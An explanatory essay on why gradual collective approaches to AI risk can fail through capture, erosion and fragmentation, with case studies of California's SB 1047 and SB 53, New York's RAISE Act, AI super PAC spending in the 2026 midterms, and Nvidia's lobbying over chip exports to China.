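# How gradual collective approaches to AI risk fail: capture, erosion and fragmentation

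## What a gradual collective route to AI safety is, and how one can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Many people who work on AI fear that an AGI its builders cannot control could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. They describe a period of danger that begins when someone becomes able to build an AGI and ends when nobody can destroy the world with one anymore.

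Proposals for ending that period fall roughly into two kinds. A *pivotal act* is a single large action, usually by one group, that ends the danger. A *pivotal process* ends it through many acts by many people and institutions over time, such as laws, company commitments, technical standards, treaties and inspections. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "pivotal process", which means the same thing as "gradual collective route".

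### Why the danger has to end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI (2017) argued that nobody yet knows what the best future looks like, and that trying to settle the question in a hurry would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period in which to think, which it can't have until it ends the "acute risk period", in which AGI threatens to cause a catastrophe within a few decades. MIRI thought this would most likely be done by a single trustworthy project with a lead over its rivals. The project would build an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities, make sure it did what its builders intended, and use it for a few science and engineering tasks sufficient to end the danger.

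Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a harsher case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other developers will have the power to destroy the world two years after the leading one gains it. If every powerful actor held back, that would only delay the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. He concluded that whoever builds AGI first must use it to stop the rest. His example was "burn all GPUs", the processors on which AI runs. He said he did not advocate this and offered it to show how drastic the act would have to be. He also held that no mild version exists, because anything strong enough to stop every other project is too powerful for weakness to make it safe.

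Collective aims have gained ground since. In 2023 even MIRI changed its strategy and began to work for an agreement among major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In July 2026, according to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

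### Critch's proposal

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, distinguished the change humanity needs from how it comes about. His example was an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running an AI out of human control. If one institution imposed this system on the world, it would be carrying out a pivotal act. If several states and companies each supplied a part, with one designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory, they would reach the same outcome through a pivotal process. Critch asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, since his point was about who builds it.

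Yudkowsky argued that no weak act would be enough, so somebody must build something strong. Critch agreed that weak acts would not be enough but concluded that no single actor should attempt a strong one. A laboratory that plans to destroy its rivals' hardware frightens them and makes them desperate to get there first. It also has to hire people willing to violate property law and state borders for the greater good, and its chief executive may worry that they will do the same to the company. A process spread over many institutions causes less alarm, doesn't need such recruits, and can change the world one part at a time.

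Critch claimed that a distributed process was safer and more practicable than one group acting alone, but he did not predict that it would succeed. He said it involves "a ton of coordination problems".

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the immune system sounded gentle because Critch had left it vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, he said, and deal with the countries that refused. This is a good objection to the example but a weaker one to collective routes in general. Governments already inspect aircraft and nuclear plants across borders without a world dictatorship, though never as completely as would be necessary if Yudkowsky is right about the danger.

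"Safer" can also mean either that a process is less likely to cause a disaster or that a disaster is less likely overall. A slow process with many participants is safer in the first sense, but a disaster may still happen while the participants deliberate. How much this advantage matters depends on how often and how quickly such processes fail. Whether failure would justify acting alone is a separate dispute.

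In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch later wrote that he expected human extinction to come through "industrial dehumanization", as some 1 to 10% of people gradually come to tolerate an economy that pushes humans out. This danger would have no decisive moment, which makes it more important that institutions last for a long time.

### Seven ways to fail

In *regulatory capture*, regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. For example, a town might let the owners of its taxi firms run the taxi licensing board, which then refuses new licences for twenty years to keep out competitors.

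*Erosion* is the step-by-step weakening, delay or reinterpretation of a rule that formally survives. For example, a village may keep its speed limit of 30 while the police stop fining drivers at 35, then at 40, and then altogether at weekends. *Decoupling* is a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does. It can look similar to erosion from outside, but it may be there from the first day, as when café staff initial every hour on the washroom cleaning sheet without doing the cleaning.

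*Fragmentation* occurs when authority over one problem is split among jurisdictions or forums whose rules differ or conflict. For example, if three counties share a river and each sets its own limit on factory waste, a tannery can move to the county with the loosest limit.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that no one can fairly be held responsible for it. For example, a hospital patient receives ten times the right dose. The doctor wrote the prescription unclearly, the pharmacist guessed, the nurse was covering two wards, and the manager who drew up the rota had no one else to send.

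Under a *consensus rule*, a decision passes only if no participant objects, and *consensus stalemate* follows when someone always objects. Suppose ten flat owners need unanimous agreement to replace a leaking roof, and the ground-floor owner, who stays dry, votes against it every year. If the owners do agree on something, it will probably be the *lowest common denominator*, an agreement no stronger than the least willing party will accept, such as covering the roof with a tarpaulin.

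The last way to fail is *collapse in a crisis*. For example, neighbouring fire brigades promise to lend one another engines. They honour the promise for years when barns catch fire, but when a wildfire threatens the whole region, every brigade keeps its engines at home.

One failure often leads to another. The tannery that can move between counties can also threaten to move, and the two stricter counties may respond by overlooking its discharges, so that fragmentation leads to erosion. The failures also differ in who is to blame, since capture requires someone to pursue it, while the hospital overdose could happen even if everyone meant well.

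### Telling failure from compromise

People use these words loosely, especially "capture". Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. She argued that winners and losers in a policy fight apply the label differently, and hypothesized that groups that fail to get their way are more likely to call the process captured. Nearly every law disappoints someone, so disappointment is poor evidence of capture. Better evidence is what the makers of a rule wanted it to do, what it does now, who changed it, and what would have happened without it.

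Whether a collective approach has failed depends on what its makers meant it to do. The usual definition of capture presupposes an idea of the public interest, as the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) pointed out, and people disagree about what that is. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested using the public interest as expressed in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This test works well when an agency drifts from its statute but badly when an industry has shaped the statute, because the agency can then faithfully apply a captured law. In that case, a better test is the bill as its sponsors introduced it, together with the harm they said it would prevent.

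Erosion and decoupling both leave a rule's text unchanged, so finding out what the rule does now requires looking at practice as well as the text.

Most accusations of capture claim more than their evidence shows about who moved the rule. Under the strict definition by Carpenter and the Harvard Business School professor David Moss, policy must move towards the industry's interests consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) compared the common standard of proof to convicting a son of murder because neighbours heard him quarrel with his father days before the death.

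One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would in time become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss observed that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

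Carpenter and Moss made a similar complaint about a study of American limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms had stopped asking for changes to the rule once they complied with it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss replied that the firms could also have stopped because of inertia, a political system that makes any change hard, or broad public support for the rule. Officials may also loosen a rule because new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than they thought, and a change made for that reason is not a failure.

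The hardest question is what would have happened without the rule, and Engstrom's plea for rigour rests largely on it. Neighbouring places without such a rule offer some guidance, as does the industry's conduct before the rule came in. Suppose a legislature sets out to halve emissions of a pollutant and, after factory owners object, settles for a cut of one third. If emissions then fall by a third and would otherwise have stayed level, the legislature has made a compromise. But suppose the factories were going to cut by a third anyway to save money, and the owners secured a clause forbidding towns to demand more. The law may contain the same number, but it now achieves less than having no law, because towns could otherwise have demanded deeper cuts.

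### How long rules last, and how many have to hold

OpenAI's *AI policy window* described "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. It is easy to overestimate how long a safeguard will last. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new government or company board will withdraw a rule, the rule has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of lasting ten years. By the end of the seventh year, it is more likely than not to have been withdrawn. For a 90% chance of lasting the decade, the yearly risk would have to be about 1%.

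This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. A rule that has survived several elections may have gained supporters, which would lower its later risk, while fast-changing technology may raise the risk. The calculation also counts only withdrawal. If there is a separate 10% yearly chance that erosion makes the rule ineffective while its text stays in place, the chance of a working rule after ten years falls to 0.81 to the power of ten, about 12%.

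Suppose five jurisdictions adopt the same safeguard, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping it in force. The chance that all five keep it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that all five drop it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, so the chance that at least one keeps it is 99.97%.

Which of these numbers matters depends on how one country's failure or success affects the others. If a company can move a forbidden project to whichever country permits it, and an accident there harms everyone, safety requires every country's rules to hold. *AGI Ruin* describes this case, and even with five fairly reliable governments, at least one fails two times out of three. One country is enough when its efforts benefit everyone. For example, a country that requires developers to publish their safety tests informs the whole world, and a country that makes a component every AI project needs can set terms for all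 of them. Economists call these weakest-link and best-shot problems. Many cases lie in between. If safety needs any four of the five governments to succeed, the chance of safety is 74%, and if it needs any three, 94%.

The 99.97% figure depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. A common shock, such as a war or a trade dispute, might have a 10% chance of occurring and bring down all five safeguards when it does. Each jurisdiction's safeguard could still hold 80% of the time overall if it held about 89% of the time when no shock came. But the chance that at least one holds would fall to 90%, making total failure about 300 times as likely. The chance that all five hold would rise from 33% to 50%, because failures would tend to happen at the same time. Shared causes of failure are therefore a problem where people rely on one safeguard to back up another.

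Failures in AI governance have many shared causes. The same few companies lobby in many capitals, and legislators copy one another's laws, including the loopholes. Some developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which can let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, so one company's failure can lead to another's.

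## Company influence on frontier AI laws in California and New York

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to keep the most powerful AI models from causing mass deaths or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes.

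All three bills lost provisions before reaching their final form, usually in ways that suited AI companies. Whether this was regulatory capture depends on which provisions were removed, who wanted them removed and why the politicians agreed.

### What the bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill's main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage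 from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

SB 53, a disclosure law, requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but does not specify what companies must promise, so a company can limit its obligations under the framework by promising less.

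| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in scope | Those training models with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Duty to test | Test for critical harm before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish and follow the company's own method of assessing risk |
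| Stopping a release | Ban on release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses third parties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Liability and penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
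| Updating the scope | A state agency changes the computing threshold by regulation | A state department advises and the legislature decides |

Under SB 1047, a penalty of 10% of training cost would have been at least $10 million for any newly trained model the bill covered, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The maximum fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. However, SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently, while SB 53 allows a fine for failing to publish a document, even if no one has been hurt.

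SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadlines. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt.

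The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. The staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills in *SB 53* (2025). The New York bill required incident reports within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers among contractors as well as employees, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same penalties for a model that cost $100 million to train. New York's bill also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments that Hochul negotiated kept the 72-hour deadline but removed this ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53.

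Two other California bills deal with who checks AI companies. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with the state but would not require developers to hire one.

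### Who wanted the changes

Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 on 15 August 2024 "in response to industry advice", as Maria Bustamante reported for the European Audiovisual Observatory. He dropped the penalty for perjury and a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have overseen and enforced the rules. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing state agency replaced the division, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

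These concessions did not win over the bill's opponents. The Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 and the weakened version 30 to 9. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley still opposed the bill at the time of the veto, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. Regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when their uses were trivial. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose something better. Wiener based SB 53 partly on the group's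 June 2025 report.

SB 53's authors then narrowed it too. The committee's staff listed a dozen such changes, made "to address opposition concerns" since the committee last voted on the bill. Independent audits, due to start in 2030, were removed. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection. The attorney general lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law applies to. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they did actual harm. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models that they use internally, and would instead send the state confidential summaries.

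More than 50 organisations had registered support for the bill, including unions, child-safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic. Five had registered opposition and four said they would oppose the bill unless it was amended. Most of these nine were business or technology associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet. The amendments moved the bill towards what the nine wanted, but the number of organisations on each side is a poor measure of influence because supporters mostly wanted the bill left unchanged.

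### How to prove capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why a small group so often gets its way. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his 1971 conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as something industries buy and politicians sell. Governments can pay subsidies, fix prices, keep out new competitors and restrict rival products, which an industry cannot do for itself, and politicians need votes and money in return. The industry tends to outbid the public because each firm has a lot at stake, while each citizen loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

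One of his tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used many of them, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

AI companies have mostly wanted weaker rules, whereas the railroads wanted strict rules for others. Daniel Carpenter calls capture that weakens regulation "corrosive capture". Stigler's reasoning about which side fights harder applies to both cases.

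But it doesn't show that capture happened in a particular case. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for their strict definition, someone alleging capture must offer an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from that interest towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

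Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. In weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it.

### Applying the test

The report by Newsom's working group can serve as the account of the public interest. It is open to dispute, but Newsom commissioned it after vetoing SB 1047, so it is hard to dismiss as a list of what that bill's supporters wanted.

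By this standard, the removal of audits from SB 53 comes closest to capture. The working group emphasised independent evaluation, and the committee's staff wrote that the audit requirement matched this advice. They also listed its removal among the concessions to opponents. This evidence establishes the benchmark, the movement away from it and, in general terms, the cause, but not which opponent asked for the removal. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter on the amended bill, but the audit requirement had already been removed, and the passages the committee printed deal with other matters.

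The loss of whistleblower protection for contractors looks similar. The staff pointed out that it leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected, and the three associations had objected to any special whistleblower law for AI. The working group had suggested protecting people who report a wider range of dangers, not only breaches of the law, but this is a less direct benchmark than its advice on evaluation.

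Opponents certainly influenced the size of the fine. The three associations wrote that even $1 million was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". But the working group's advice does not imply any particular figure, and it is reasonable to think that a disclosure law needs smaller penalties than a law on causing disasters. The cut therefore does not meet the second step of the test, so it was a bargain or a success for persuasion.

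Confidentiality for assessments of internal models is a clearer case of persuasion. The working group had warned that developers should disclose concrete vulnerabilities carefully, and the associations quoted that warning to the legislature. Lobbyists are supposed to make arguments like this one, which rested on the legislature's own expert advice.

The higher revenue threshold is odd because the associations had argued that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is, not on the size of the company. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The working group had cautioned against such thresholds for the same reason, but the legislature kept the threshold and raised it, which spared medium-sized developers. Stigler would expect an industry's leaders to want costs imposed on their smaller rivals, but these leaders got the reverse. The best explanation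 is that legislators wanted to protect smaller firms, perhaps with encouragement from companies that the three associations did not represent. Legislators also had their own reasons to control the law's scope rather than leave it to the attorney general. As a result, the working group's request for a way to keep thresholds up to date led only to an annual report.

The opponents also asked, without success, for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that others have substantially modified, and an end to the duty to justify redactions.

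Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 is evidence that the law is better than nothing. The company wrote that the law would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did, and that without it they might come under pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A developer that changes its framework must now publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. This is a small gain, provided that companies comply, even though SB 53 also bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. SB 53 is therefore a case of weak capture at most.

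The veto of SB 1047 is harder to judge. Trade associations had also made Newsom's point about small models when they opposed the bill. But *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), citing Carpenter's work, notes that a match between a rule and a group's wishes doesn't establish capture by itself. It is more telling that Newsom later signed SB 53, which places its main duties on an even narrower set of companies. If a narrow law gave false security in 2024, it presumably did so in 2025.

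It is likelier that he cared more about how burdensome the duties were than about their scope. He mentioned in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who fears losing them may hold back without any company asking, an effect political scientists call the structural power of business. Carpenter and Moss would not count this effect as capture, because their definition requires intent and action by the industry. The industry did act, but nobody has shown that its action changed Newsom's mind.

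The 2024 amendments are easier to classify: Wiener was either persuaded or made concessions to win votes. Industry advice led to the amendments, but the duties to test, to hold back dangerous models and to hire auditors all survived, and the attorney general could still sue. Replacing a new division with a board changed who would supervise the companies more than what the companies had to do.

New York's amendments moved the RAISE Act closer to both California's law and what companies wanted. A company that operates in both states benefits from one set of rules, but a governor can want consistent rules without being lobbied. The direction of the change is therefore consistent with either capture or coordination. The strongest reason to suspect capture is the loss of the release ban, because New York could have matched California's reporting forms and still kept the ban.

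### Studies of industry influence

Several research teams have studied how companies influence AI policy beyond single bills. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals.

Interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or affecting what policymakers discuss, as a channel of influence (15 of the 17 interviews). Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and academic capture, the team's term for influence over universities and their researchers, came up in 10. Information management came up in nine. Cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire, came up in seven, as did media capture.

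The California record shows advocacy because hearing documents preserve letters and amendments, but it would reveal little about agenda-setting. For instance, if nobody in Sacramento ever proposed a state licence for training large models, there would be no deleted clause to trace. The interviews are evidence of what informed people suspect, but 17 opinions cannot establish how often a channel of influence operates or whether it changes any law.

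In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture from existing literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives, such as "regulation stifles innovation", and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

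This counts only what journalists reported at four moments when lobbying was newsworthy, so it can't give a rate for ordinary times. The categories are also broader than Carpenter and Moss's. A company that breaks copyright law may be doing wrong without having swayed any regulator, and a claim that regulation stifles innovation can be sincere and, for a given rule, true. Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 expressed a similar worry, and this method would treat it as a sign of capture whether or not he was right about the bill.

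Tran and colleagues studied what companies wrote to US federal agencies, which accept comments from anyone when they propose a rule or ask for information. The team gathered 13,698 comments from ten agencies' AI-related dockets (files on particular proposals), 40 in all. They discarded attachments under two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other material, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited, and checked the results against 101 documents they had annotated by hand.

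The team tested the theory of "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. Compared with businesses, and for comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, which suggests a division of labour between the two.

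Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations made 55% of all citations by commenters to their own publications, but only ten of the 38 were businesses. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of the citations were to research that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone offer little support for information capture. They acknowledged that they could not measure what regulators did with the evidence, because many of the dockets have led to no rule. The study also held comment length constant, which leaves out the volume of information. Volume is half of the theory, and businesses submitted more of the comments than any other group. Companies with direct access to officials also have little need to cite evidence in public comments. Outsiders have their best chance of being heard through these comments, so equality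 there is weak evidence of equality in private meetings, testimony or money.

None of these studies traces a specific request to a specific change in a law. The SB 53 record comes closer because legislative staff wrote down what changed and attributed the changes to the opposition, but it covers only one bill.

### Fear of capture as a reason not to regulate

Opponents of AI laws also use the theory of capture. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that new technologies regularly provoke panic and then bad legislation, and that companies such as Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather rely on general law, such as negligence and fraud law, which judges adapt case by case and no single industry can write for itself.

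*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case against a central AI regulator. It concedes that the technology industry has seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, but argues that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others, who might capture the regulator and use it to hold AI back.

SB 1047 is a fair test of both predictions. If the bill protected the biggest developers, they ought to have supported it, but OpenAI opposed it. The bill also made the abuse that critics feared harder. A state agency could change the computing power threshold that brought a model under the law, but not the requirement that a newly trained model cost over $100 million, so it could not extend the law to ordinary start-ups. The bill gave the AI industry one of nine seats on the board that approved these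 changes, and barred every member from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board's remit was weapons, cyberattacks and other grave harms to public safety, so it would have been of little use to a lawyers' association worried about chatbots.

SB 1047 also would not have replaced the general law that Dickinson prefers, because its duties would have added to any that existing law imposed. His objection to rigid statutes applies better to the fixed figure of 10^26 operations, which more efficient training methods could make obsolete, though the bill required the agency to revise it every year.

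OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but companies can be wrong about what will benefit them, and the bill could still have helped the largest developers. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to adapt, and a firm afraid of liability might have stopped. Small businesses that build on those models would then have had to buy access from the leading companies. Nobody can check this, since the bill never took effect. If the evidence on SB 53's amendments is too weak to show capture with confidence under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a forecast of a law's effects falls much further short.

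A legislature that abandons an AI bill because industry might capture it gives the bill's industry opponents the result they wanted. It can also leave AI with too little regulation or none, the outcome of capture that Wei and colleagues' experts feared most. This doesn't make people who warn of capture insincere. Dickinson, for example, makes the same case about printing presses, comic books and elevators. But legislators should ask for the same proof from someone who predicts that industry will capture a law as from someone who claims that capture weakened it.

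*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes private oversight as an alternative, but private oversight would also have to withstand company influence. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, as SB 813's original design would have allowed, a lenient certifier will attract more customers than a strict one. The attorney general would then have to be willing to withdraw approval from a certifier that the whole industry preferred.

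## Company money and access in Washington

In Sacramento and Albany, AI companies and their trade associations fought mostly over the wording of bills. In Washington, wealthy people in the industry also tried to influence who was elected to Congress, while Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, took its case directly to the president.

### Two networks of donors

A super PAC is an American campaign group that may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the biggest network of AI super PACs, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and national rules that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25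 million. Its strategy came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that raised a huge fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

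Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. An independent tracker run by the writer Molly White shows only $79 million in AI super PAC spending, across 68 House and Senate seats. It excludes races for state office, which may explain part of the gap. Fairshake spent $166 million in the same elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

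### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, finished second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

The evidence that the AI industry removed Bores, a lawmaker who had regulated it, is weaker than it first appears. Bores had almost twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him and still lost, so money may not have decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's donors did not gain an ally.

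The victory also lost them support. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The defeat could still have helped the donors by frightening other legislators. A state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could draw millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and may not count on Public First to counter it.

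### Why the win rate says little

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg reported the results. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

The first record looks better mainly because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. A group that endorsed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect 42 winners even if it spent nothing.

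Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race, where linked groups spent $4.8 million, by Stan's figure, on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the heavily Republican state.

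Better evidence of influence would be a legislator who dropped a bill after a threat, or a candidate who talked about AI safety and later avoided it. Researchers could also compare the votes of members who received money with those of similar members who did not, but they would have to allow for donors choosing people who already agree with them. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 of support and spoke of preserving American innovation, but he may have held that view all along.

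Bloomberg's account does not identify anyone who abandoned a bill, and the clearest change of position it describes was toward regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

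Spending on safe seats can still make sense as a way to gain access. A member certain to return to Congress will be there when a bill comes up, and blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will usually need at least four Republican votes. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point when he told advocates of regulation to build a broad coalition.

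### How Nvidia won permission to sell to China

Nvidia's campaign cost much less. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, the company spent $4.97 million on direct federal lobbying in 2025, about what Leading the Future's groups spent on the losing candidate in South Carolina.

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for an exception and built a close relationship with President Trump. He argues that competing in China within security limits preserves American leadership, while a complete ban would speed up the development of rival Chinese chips. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

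The same month, Nvidia won a lobbying fight in Congress over the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The act's supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which carries many measures that might not pass alone because Congress has passed it every year for half a century. Nvidia led the lobbying against the act with White House backing, and congressional leaders left it out of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the outcome "a massive lobbying win".

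According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule required applicants to show that exports would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product.

Licensing records that a House committee published in November show how the department applied the rule. Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,868, about a quarter. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Tencent received all 150,000 it had requested, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD also won approvals, but the Pentagon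 did not formally list them until June 2026 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*).

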